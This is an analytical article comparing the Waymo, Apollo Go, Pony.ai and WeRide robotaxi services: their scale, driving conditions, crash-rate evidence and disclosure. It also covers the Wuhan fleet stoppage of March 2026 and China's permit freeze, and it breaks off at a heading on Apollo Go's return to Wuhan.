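# Apollo Go, Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide: what robotaxi deployments in China and the United States show about proving safety

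## What are the four services, and how do their size and driving conditions compare?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system, with or without a safety driver on board. This system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving while switched on. Engineers have worked on such cars for decades, but companies have only recently removed the safety driver and sold rides to the public in large numbers. Four of the biggest services are Waymo, which is American, and Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, which are Chinese and now also operate abroad.

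Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in American cities, mostly through its own app, but through Uber in Austin and Atlanta. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities on 2 September, just after the service opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. Wuhan is one of its main cities. Apollo Go also runs cars with nobody at the wheel in Shenzhen and Dubai and tests in London and Hong Kong, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an article on Baidu's third-quarter results.

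Pony.ai develops driverless taxis and trucks and is listed in New York and Hong Kong. It designed its current robotaxis jointly with Toyota and two Chinese carmakers, BAIC and GAC. Its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), describe services in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai, and one in Zagreb that began in April 2026.

WeRide, also listed in both places, has the widest range of products: robotaxis, small buses, street sweepers and driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. Besides Guangzhou, its robotaxis serve Abu Dhabi, Dubai, the canton of Zurich and Singapore, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the company's robotaxi revenue comes from outside China.

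### One trip, and the words for it

A passenger orders a robotaxi in an app, which accepts the trip only if it lies within the operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the engineers designed the system. The car arrives with no one in the driver's seat, the passenger unlocks it with a code, and it sets off.

All four companies describe their systems as Level 4 on the driving automation scale from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 4 system drives within set limits and must reach a safe state without a human taking over, whereas a Level 3 system may need a human to take over when prompted.

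Partway through a trip, a robotaxi may meet a lane that a road crew has closed. The system usually finds its own way round. If it cannot, a person in a support centre may help in one of two ways. In remote assistance, the person gives advice, such as which side of the cones to pass, while the car keeps control of steering and braking. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates the car in real time. If no help comes, a Level 4 system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for when a trip cannot or should not continue. A standard example is stopping on the hard shoulder.

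The trip counts towards the company's driverless distance because nobody in the car could have taken over. If a safety driver had been in the front seat, it would count only towards the total distance driven in automated mode. If the car had hit something, the company would include the crash in the rate it compares with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

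A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some places require one by law. In US law, a recall is a formal notice and remedy for a safety defect. For robotaxis the remedy is usually a software update, so a recall of thousands of cars can be completed without taking any of them to a garage.

### Fleets, rides and distance

Nearly every figure below originally comes from the companies. Waymo's fleet size is inferred from its recalls. The forecasting site FutureSearch found 4,488 vehicles in the November filings, up from 3,871 in June. It also counted 15 Waymo cities by late October. A recall can include cars that were not carrying passengers at the time, so the number of working taxis may be lower.

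The best figure for Waymo's ridership is still more than 500,000 paid trips a week, from Axios' June article *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*. Axios first printed 250,000 trips and 1,500 cars, then corrected the numbers to 500,000 and 3,500. In November, a company spokesperson still put weekly trips at over half a million, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo also publishes a running count of its driverless miles, which it calls "rider-only" miles.

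| Service | Fleet | Cities | Paid rides | Total automated distance | Driverless distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 (November 2026 recalls) | 15 (late October) | Over 500,000 a week (June) | – | 271.3m miles, or 437m km (to June) | FutureSearch; Axios; Waymo |
| Apollo Go | – | 30, some with tests only (October) | – | Over 390m km (to 31 October), of which about 34m in the third quarter | Over 240m km (second-quarter report) | 杨; Baidu's second-quarter report |
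| Pony.ai | 2,768 (30 September) | Target of 20 by year-end | – | – | – | Pony AI |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 (31 October) | Guangzhou and four places abroad | 21 per car per day in Guangzhou (third quarter) | – | – | WeRide; 凤凰网 |

A dash means there is no current company-wide figure to compare with the others. Many figures are missing, and the available ones are easy to misread.

Apollo Go has driven 390 million km and Waymo 437 million, but these totals aren't directly comparable because Apollo Go's includes driving with a safety driver on board. In its second-quarter report, Baidu said that over 240 million of Apollo Go's 350 million km were driverless. That driverless distance was a little more than half of Waymo's count at about the same time.

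The current pace differs even more. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million km) in California in the third quarter, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which analysed figures that the California Public Utilities Commission publishes from operators' filings. Apollo Go drove only 34 million km across all its cities.

The number of rides is not a reliable guide to distance driven. Of those Californian miles, 47.9% had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier, and rides fell 3% while miles rose 18%. A safety study should count the empty miles in full, since an empty car can still hit a pedestrian, but a measure of service should exclude them. Rides per car make a slightly fairer comparison. Waymo's June figures work out at about 20 rides per car per day, close to WeRide's 21 in Guangzhou. But WeRide chose to publish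 its figure for one city, while Waymo's is an average over eleven.

Fleet counts also mix cars that a company owns with cars it has sold. Pony.ai's partners buy the robotaxis, operate them and pay a licence fee over the life of the vehicle, according to 杨's *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (2026). Pony.ai's product revenue grew 124.5% in the first nine months of 2026 and its service revenue 66%, a difference due mainly to robotaxi deliveries to partners, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026).

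Figures for promised cars need even more caution. 杨 wrote that Uber and others had committed to more than 4,000 vehicles, but Pony AI itself said agreements for the 4,000 vehicles abroad were still being negotiated. WeRide's partners abroad likewise pay for the fleet and handle most of its operation. This arrangement affects safety as well as accounting, because two companies share the work of keeping each car safe.

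City counts are probably the least useful numbers. Apollo Go's 30 cities include London, where it is only testing. WeRide's "13 countries and more than 60 cities", repeated in 新快报's *文远知行Q3季度营收3.2亿元创新高，海外占比近半* (2026), covers its whole autonomous-driving business, including buses and sweepers. The company also advertises Spain's first national Level 4 operating licence, but its cars there are still mapping and testing. Pony.ai's paid service in Zagreb began in April, but its rides with nobody at the wheel began in September as a trial for invited passengers. Waymo's count also depends on the unit. In the same week, Compton counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas, citing Bloomberg's estimates.

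### Where and when the cars drive

The most careful side-by-side account of driving conditions is *Comparing Robotaxis*, in which Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who specialises in automated driving, describes several rides he took as a passenger with Apollo Go in Wuhan and Waymo in San Francisco in early 2025. He warns that the two cities differ in almost everything that matters to a driver, and that a few rides can show a system to be unsafe but can never show it to be safe. One bad manoeuvre is enough to reveal a fault, but serious crashes are so rare per kilometre that even a poor system would get through most passengers' handful of trips without one. His observations are therefore good evidence about where the cars went and how they behaved, but very weak evidence about crash risk.

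The clearest difference was freeway use. Apollo Go used freeways in Wuhan. Waymo had the state's permission to use them but did not appear to be doing so, which at least doubled the time of one of Smith's trips. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 and resumed them in late July. Popa reported that in November 2026 Waymo lost access to California's freeways and paused freeway rides everywhere else, so its passengers again have none.

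Waymo had the advantage in city centres. It served San Francisco's business district, while Apollo Go left out Wuhan's, though Apollo Go did cover areas that Americans would call dense. The other Chinese companies have since expanded into city centres. WeRide covers two whole districts of central Guangzhou, Tianhe and Haizhu, plus the core of a third. Pony.ai has joined its zones in the centre and in the outlying Nansha district into one area of more than 1,000 square km, which Pony AI likened to almost nine San Franciscos. That comparison is slightly generous to Pony.ai, because Waymo's service around San Francisco extends far beyond the city limits. It covered more than 860 square km in September, according to estimates that Herger relayed. In late October Waymo announced almost 250 more square miles (about 650 square km) across five markets, including the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo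 adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

A company can make pickups easier for its cars by limiting where they stop. Apollo Go stopped only at fixed points, and some places inside its service area were nearly two kilometres from the nearest one. If something blocked the spot, the car waited, and at one popular place several robotaxis queued up. Some of the spots were in live traffic lanes. Waymo's cars came to almost any address and chose a free place to stop at the kerb. This is more convenient for passengers but harder for the system, which has to assess a new kerb each time. Waymo was less flexible when a passenger asked to end a ride early, as the car could go on for several minutes and several blocks.

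Neither service broke speed limits. On freeways with an 80 km/h limit, Apollo Go's cars never exceeded 72 km/h. The surrounding traffic was faster, and other drivers honked. Both services ran around the clock.

Smith learned little from the rides about how the services handle bad weather. He saw no snow in Wuhan, although it sometimes snows there. On an earlier visit to Beijing, in 2023, he rode with Apollo Go while there was ice on the roads, when the company was warning that bad weather might interrupt service. Waymo has since opened in Denver, where snow is routine, but rain can still interrupt its service. According to FutureSearch, Waymo paused service in the Bay Area on 23 November 2026 because of storms and gradually restarted it two days later.

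He also thought the Apollo Go trips were harder. They included complex freeway merges, a junction with pedestrians and motorcycles but no signals, and officers directing traffic by hand. This is one man's impression, but it matters for every crash rate that a company publishes, because the total counts a kilometre on a quiet avenue the same as a kilometre through that junction.

### Who helps when the car is stuck

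Apollo Go's support centre in Wuhan had remote drivers who could steer, brake and accelerate using car-like controls. Waymo's remote assistants gave advice and, according to the company, did not direct steering, braking or acceleration in real time. Smith could not tell from the back seat when a human was involved, but he suspected remote driving in a few episodes when the car drove more assertively. In one, his car was stuck between two streams of merging traffic until, he guessed, a remote driver got it out.

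This led him to doubt the Level 4 label for both companies. Suppose an Apollo Go car calls for a remote driver and none responds. If it then reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, it is Level 4. If it is left on a dangerous path or in a dangerous place while it waits, it is arguably Level 3. A Waymo car that waits for advice by pausing in a live lane, as no human driver would, is arguably Level 3 too. He did not know which of these the cars would do. The definition does not settle the matter, because people in the field no longer agree on whether a stop in a traffic lane counts as a minimal risk condition. The later stoppage of Apollo Go cars in Wuhan showed that the question has practical consequences.

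Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, Hubbard found. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles or so. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter, so the need for help has been growing in proportion to the driving.

A comparable intervention rate for Apollo Go would have to be interpreted differently, because in some of its interventions a human may be driving the car remotely. Those kilometres could still count as driverless, since the term usually refers only to who is in the car.

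Much less is clear about the other two companies. WeRide says it provides technology and "remote support" abroad, which could mean giving advice or steering. For Pony.ai, 虎嗅网 lists a fall in the number of support staff as one thing to watch for when judging whether the company's growth can last, but that is a measure of cost and doesn't show what the staff do.

### The Road to Autonomy index

Autnmy AI, a research and advisory firm, launched a ranking of robotaxi services called Road to Autonomy on 17 June 2026. Axios, which had access to the database before anyone else, reported that Waymo ranked first, followed by Apollo Go, Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla.

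The firm's proprietary algorithm uses public information to score each company from 0 to 100 on six factors. Autonomous operations, scale and revenue together make up 70% of the score, and commercial partnerships, manufacturing and safety transparency make up the other 30%. If the last three are weighted equally, which is an assumption here, safety transparency is worth 10 points. A company that scores 90 on each of the three main factors would then lead one that scores 60 on each by 21 points. If the trailing company scored 100 on safety transparency and the leader scored 0, the trailing company would recover only 10 of those 21 points.

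The weighting seems reasonable for its stated purpose of separating companies with a working business from those with demonstrations. But no weighting of the six factors would make them a good guide to safety, because none of them is a crash rate. The closest is how open a company is, and a company could be entirely open about a bad safety record.

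## What do the companies disclose about crashes, and can their safety records be compared?

A crash rate is the number of crashes, under a fixed definition, divided by the distance driven. Judging whether the rate is good also requires a comparable crash rate for human drivers on the same kinds of road. Waymo publishes all of this. For Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, the public has some distance totals and general claims about safety, which are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

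Crash counts are misleading without the distance driven. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crashes per mile fell.

A broad definition of a crash can distort comparisons just as much. Waymo says that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a minor collision, so a total that includes them can't be compared directly with one from police records.

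Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles involved. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes its fleet look over 70% more dangerous relative to human drivers than it is.

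### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest results run to the end of June 2026 and cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are per million miles. They include crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
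| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with the federal regulator. The company also publishes the report numbers and its mileage, so outsiders can recalculate its crash rates, although they have to trust its mileage figures.

Waymo built the benchmark from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

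The choice of benchmark matters a great deal when comparing cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Nearly all of that gap comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo's previous edition, which covered 51 million fewer miles, also implies about three serious crashes, so there may have been none from April to June. But Waymo marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so some recent serious crashes may be missing from the count.

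Waymo's advantage is much bigger in some kinds of crash than in others. At junctions, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with a predicted 404. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and crashes of this type now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In September, Waymo said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This figure is the number of injury crashes the benchmark predicts minus the number Waymo had, assuming one injured person per crash. It also assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every mile Waymo's cars drove. This is doubtful because Hubbard found that the cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a rider, although human taxi drivers also cover many miles empty.

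Some differences in driving conditions remain. Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, and its data include hardly any driving in snow.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has checked Waymo's record by a different method. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the total for human drivers, while the institute's study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), removed from the robotaxi total the crashes that a human driver would not have reported.

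Researchers took the federal reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened under manual control, or were not real crashes (for example, the car ran over small debris), which left 736. They read the written account of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

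Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, over 222 billion non-freeway miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Los Angeles makes up a much larger share of the human mileage than of Waymo's, but when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mix of cities, Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

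Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Only two crashes underlie this figure, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars. That estimate comes from 13 crashes, and its interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no real difference.

Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring but partly a coincidence, because the underlying rates differ so much. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported injuries. Across all police-reportable crashes, it found Waymo only 35% better than human drivers in San Francisco. It found Waymo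 3% worse in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on judgement, often from accounts with little detail. But the researchers found signs of police involvement in 68% of the cases they had judged reportable and only 16% of the others, which suggests that their judgements were fairly consistent.

The roads are also only roughly matched. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the two groups probably drove on different mixes of streets.

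Waymo's injury rate also looks better because some of its cars are empty when they crash. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much empty cars lower the injury rate.

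The study classified the crashes independently, but Waymo supplied both the crash accounts and the mileage. Its data end in 2024, and Waymo has driven four-fifths of its miles to date since then. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other companies or new locations. They add that doing better than the average human driver doesn't make a service "safe", because that average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive driving.

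### Why the federal reports give no rate

Both analyses depend on the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The order, in force since 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules for reporting crashes. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. Other crashes that damage property go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something. Before the $1,000 threshold took effect in June 2025, companies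 had to report almost any contact, so a later fall in reported crashes may reflect only the new rule.

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far they drive, so a hundred crash reports could come from 10 million miles or from 100 million. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the written account of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operating domain.

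As a result, the institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo. It counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, but had no mileage figure to divide them by. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, with supervised driving kept separate. They also ask for one main record per crash, the injury scale that police use, and a clear distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. Without these changes, researchers must read hundreds of accounts by hand for each new study, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable.

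The institute and others commented when NHTSA sought to renew the order in spring 2026. NHTSA kept it unchanged, describing it as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. That purpose is reasonable because one alarming crash can justify an investigation, however many miles a company's cars have driven. But the US has no other national database that could be used to compare companies' safety records. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of what companies must report.

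### What Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide claim

On 17 November 2026, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in Shenzhen that robotaxis in service had a safety record about ten times that of human drivers. 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026) reports this as a claim about robotaxis in general, while the headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) applies it only to Apollo Go. Neither article gives a crash count, defines a crash or explains how the figure was calculated.

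Waymo also calls its cars "more than 10 times safer", according to Axios. Its figures support this for serious injuries, where the ratio is about 19, but not for injuries of any kind, where it is between five and six. Li's claim lacks the detail needed for the same check.

The Wire China, a news magazine, gathered claims from Pony.ai and WeRide in early 2026. The table compares what each company provides with the three requirements for a fair comparison.

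| Company | Crashes | Distance | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Individual crashes, with federal report numbers | Driverless miles by city | Local police records, adjusted for area |
| Baidu | "Excellent safety record" | Company-wide totals | About ten times as safe, no method given |
| Pony.ai | No major accident | 60m km | Insurance costs half as much as for a typical taxi |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 days of safe public operation | – | – |

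A dash means the claim comes without one. WeRide's measure is the least informative, because it would be the same for a fleet of one car as for a fleet of a thousand. Pony.ai's insurance cost is more interesting, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. But the price also depends on the cover and the value of the car.

The same article cites tests by the German consultancy P3, which placed Pony.ai and WeRide close to Waymo in most categories of driving performance and design. Baidu's results varied more, and its safety drivers intervened more often. These tests, like Smith's rides, are weak evidence about crash risk.

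Chinese authorities receive crash information that the public doesn't. Under national rules from 2021 on road tests and demonstration services, an operator must tell the provincial or city authorities within 24 hours about a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. The rules don't create a public database like NHTSA's.

Outsiders therefore rely heavily on the press and bystanders' videos. That is how people learned, for example, that an Apollo Go car had driven into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists only three incidents, and another company ran the car in one of them. Waymo's own figures imply about 180 injury crashes, but this difference is not evidence that Baidu is safer.

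### What changed when they tested in California

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have all tested cars in California, which helps show whether disclosure depends on the company or the law. Teoh and colleagues note that since 2014 the state has required companies testing Level 4 cars on public roads to report every crash that causes an injury or any property damage. It has also required yearly totals of test miles. The Chinese companies therefore had to report crashes and mileage under the same rules as Waymo.

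In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car with nobody at the wheel hit a central divider and a road sign in Fremont, California. No one was hurt. California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing, and in March 2022 the company recalled three cars to correct the software. The crash would not have met the injury threshold in China's 24-hour rule, but in the US both the fault and the remedy were made public.

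Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked with California's regulators, told The Wire China that data from Chinese companies' work in the state "did not inspire confidence about safety". He also recalled a demonstration ride in which a Chinese company had its car drive aggressively to impress investors. He named no company and gave no dates, so his remarks are weak evidence about today's cars.

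The law explains much of the difference in crash reporting, but Waymo also chose to publish its national mileage and a human-driver benchmark. A company with good results has more reason to publish such figures, so not publishing them might count slightly against the others, though not nearly enough to rank the companies.

### Whose crash was it in Zhuzhou?

Even with complete crash reports, it could be unclear which company's record a crash belongs to. On 6 December 2025 a robotaxi run by Hello, a Shanghai bike-sharing company, hit two pedestrians at a crossing in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, and trapped one underneath. Both went into intensive care. Hello had started its trial there only weeks before. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that the road was wet from cleaning and the car couldn't stop in time. The same person said Hello had acquired vehicles from Apollo Go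 but lacked the data, experience and infrastructure to run them safely.

Counting the crash against Hello, the operator, gives it a very high crash rate because its service had driven so little, while counting it against Baidu, the developer, barely changes the rate for Apollo Go, which has driven hundreds of millions of kilometres. The AI Incident Database lists Baidu as developer and Hello as deployer, which seems a sensible way to record the crash but doesn't settle who was responsible. That depends on whether the fault lay in the original system, in something Hello changed, or in how Hello maintained and supervised the car. Police commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, and Hello's service in the city has remained suspended.

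If a company counted only crashes of cars it operated itself, it could improve its record by handing its riskiest routes to a partner. This also matters for Pony.ai and WeRide, whose partners run many of the cars. The US order deals with part of this problem by covering both manufacturers and operators.

### How far must a fleet drive without a death?

Suppose a fleet drives *n* km and nobody dies. If its true death rate is *r* per km, the chance of no deaths over that distance is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. This happens when *rn* is about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

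For a hypothetical 240 million km without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is 1.25 per 100 million km. The US rate in 2024 was about 0.75, so this record could not rule out that the fleet was deadlier than human drivers. A fleet with the US average death rate would have about a one in six chance of driving that far without a death. Chinese official statistics usually give deaths per 10,000 vehicles rather than per kilometre, so the US rate is only a stand-in for a Chinese benchmark. If the Chinese rate were twice as high, the distances needed would halve.

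To show that it matches a rate of 0.75 deaths per 100 million km, a fleet must drive 400 million km (3/0.75 × 100 million) without a death, or 4 billion km to show that it is ten times safer. The longer distance would take about 29 years at Apollo Go's pace in the third quarter of 2026, though a growing fleet would need less time.

Even a fleet that really was ten times safer would probably fail this test, because over 4 billion km it would have three deaths on average and only a 5% chance of none. Proof is still possible after a death, but it requires more driving. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and proving parity takes about 630 million km. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, whereas companies keep changing their software.

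If "no major accident" means no deaths, Pony.ai's 60 million km gives an upper bound of 5 deaths per 100 million km, almost seven times the US rate. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes over 50 million miles is also weak evidence of safety. At the rate of the human drivers in the insurance institute's study, who were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, only about one would be expected over that distance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

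Injury crashes are common enough to judge much sooner than deaths. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out to about 230 injury crashes per 100 million km, roughly 300 times the figure for deaths. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo had about 180. Chance could plausibly shift Waymo's count by about 15%, which is far less than the gap.

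Deaths may not fall as much as injuries, because a system could be good at avoiding ordinary crashes and still have a rare, lethal fault. Waymo has tried to test this by recreating fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had set them off, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it covers only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, and a robotaxi might cause other kinds.

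Distance is no longer the obstacle to proving safety, at least for injury crashes. A fleet as safe as Waymo's, measured against the same benchmark, would typically need only about 5 million km to show that it had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Apollo Go drives that far in about two weeks.

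## What happened when the fleets failed, and how did regulators respond?

Crash rates are a poor guide to faults that affect a whole fleet at once. The cars in a fleet run much the same software and depend on the same support centre, so a shared fault can stop many of them within the same hour. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025 and to Apollo Go in Wuhan in March 2026. Shared faults can also be less conspicuous, such as a flaw in Waymo's software that made cars across its fleet liable to drive past stopped school buses.

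### The Wuhan stoppage

Late on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the police about Apollo Go cars stuck in the middle of the road. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some were on the city's ring roads, in fast traffic.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that his car stopped abruptly that evening on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and the 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, as Wang reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility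 at scale*. Apollo Go offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

Another passenger got help much faster, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a reposted newspaper article. The car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund. But ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes a passenger who was stuck on a viaduct for almost two hours, got no useful help through the SOS button or the phone on the rear screen, and had to be rescued by traffic police.

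These accounts could all be true. A support line that answers the first callers in seconds may be overwhelmed once passengers in a hundred cars are calling. The accounts also disagree less about the doors than the word "trapped" suggests. Passengers and the police officer both said the doors opened, but some people stayed inside because traffic was rushing past.

Police said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. Wang mentioned online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, and ifeng reported several such crashes, but neither gave a count.

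### What is known about the cause

Police made a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau promised to publish the investigation's conclusions and the company's corrective work. In July, Bloomberg reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, and according to FintecDaily, Baidu still hadn't done so by early September. No official explanation seems to have appeared since.

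ifeng gave a more specific explanation, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made each car stop where it was. The article presented this as fact but gave no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communications breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. The messages about a network problem also fit this explanation.

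This explanation is probably the best guess available, but a failed server or a bad update could also stop a hundred cars at once, and a support agent might well call any of these a network fault. Apollo Go had also had similar trouble in Wuhan before. FintecDaily noted that several cars stopped and blocked traffic there in July 2024, and that a map fault interrupted the service a month later.

### A nationwide freeze on permits

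Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. That month the ministries responsible for industry, public security and transport met officials from cities with robotaxis or autonomous-driving pilots and told local governments to review their services and monitor them more closely.

On 29 April, news broke that China had also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said companies could no longer add robotaxis, start test projects or enter new cities. The ministries did not respond to questions. Regulators had frozen approvals once before, for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

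Existing services outside Wuhan continued during the freeze, and Apollo Go's rivals kept expanding their fleets. According to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026), Pony.ai had over 1,700 cars by 24 May, up by about 250 in two months. WeRide had about 1,000 in China by the end of April, about 200 more than in late March.

It is unclear how they managed this. Both counts start before the freeze, so some of the cars may have been added before it began. The companies may also have held permits they had not yet used, or counted cars that weren't yet carrying passengers. *Chinese authorities impose a cooling-off period for robotaxis* (Ro, 2026) described the restriction as applying to new vehicles for passenger use, which would still have allowed the companies to add cars that weren't carrying passengers.

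WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, argued that regulators should reward companies with good safety records and penalise only those with poor ones, rather than restrict everyone. He compared this approach to aviation. His argument has some merit, because WeRide's cars hadn't stopped in Wuhan, and a company has less reason to pay for better backup systems if a rival's failure will halt its expansion anyway.

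But in April nobody outside the investigation knew the cause. If the cars had stopped because they lost their data link, other companies' cars might have had the same weakness, so it was reasonable to check them before allowing more onto the roads. A longer freeze would have been harder to defend.

Han's proposal also needs safety records that people can compare. Reuters's report on Wuhan listed one earlier incident for Pony.ai, a car that caught fire on a Beijing road in May 2025 without injuring anyone, and none for WeRide. The list was short and Chinese operators' crash reports aren't public, so either company may have had other incidents.

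Regulators finished the industry review in late June and then resumed issuing permits, city by city, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. One of the first new permits went to another developer, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

### Has Apollo Go returned to Wuhan?

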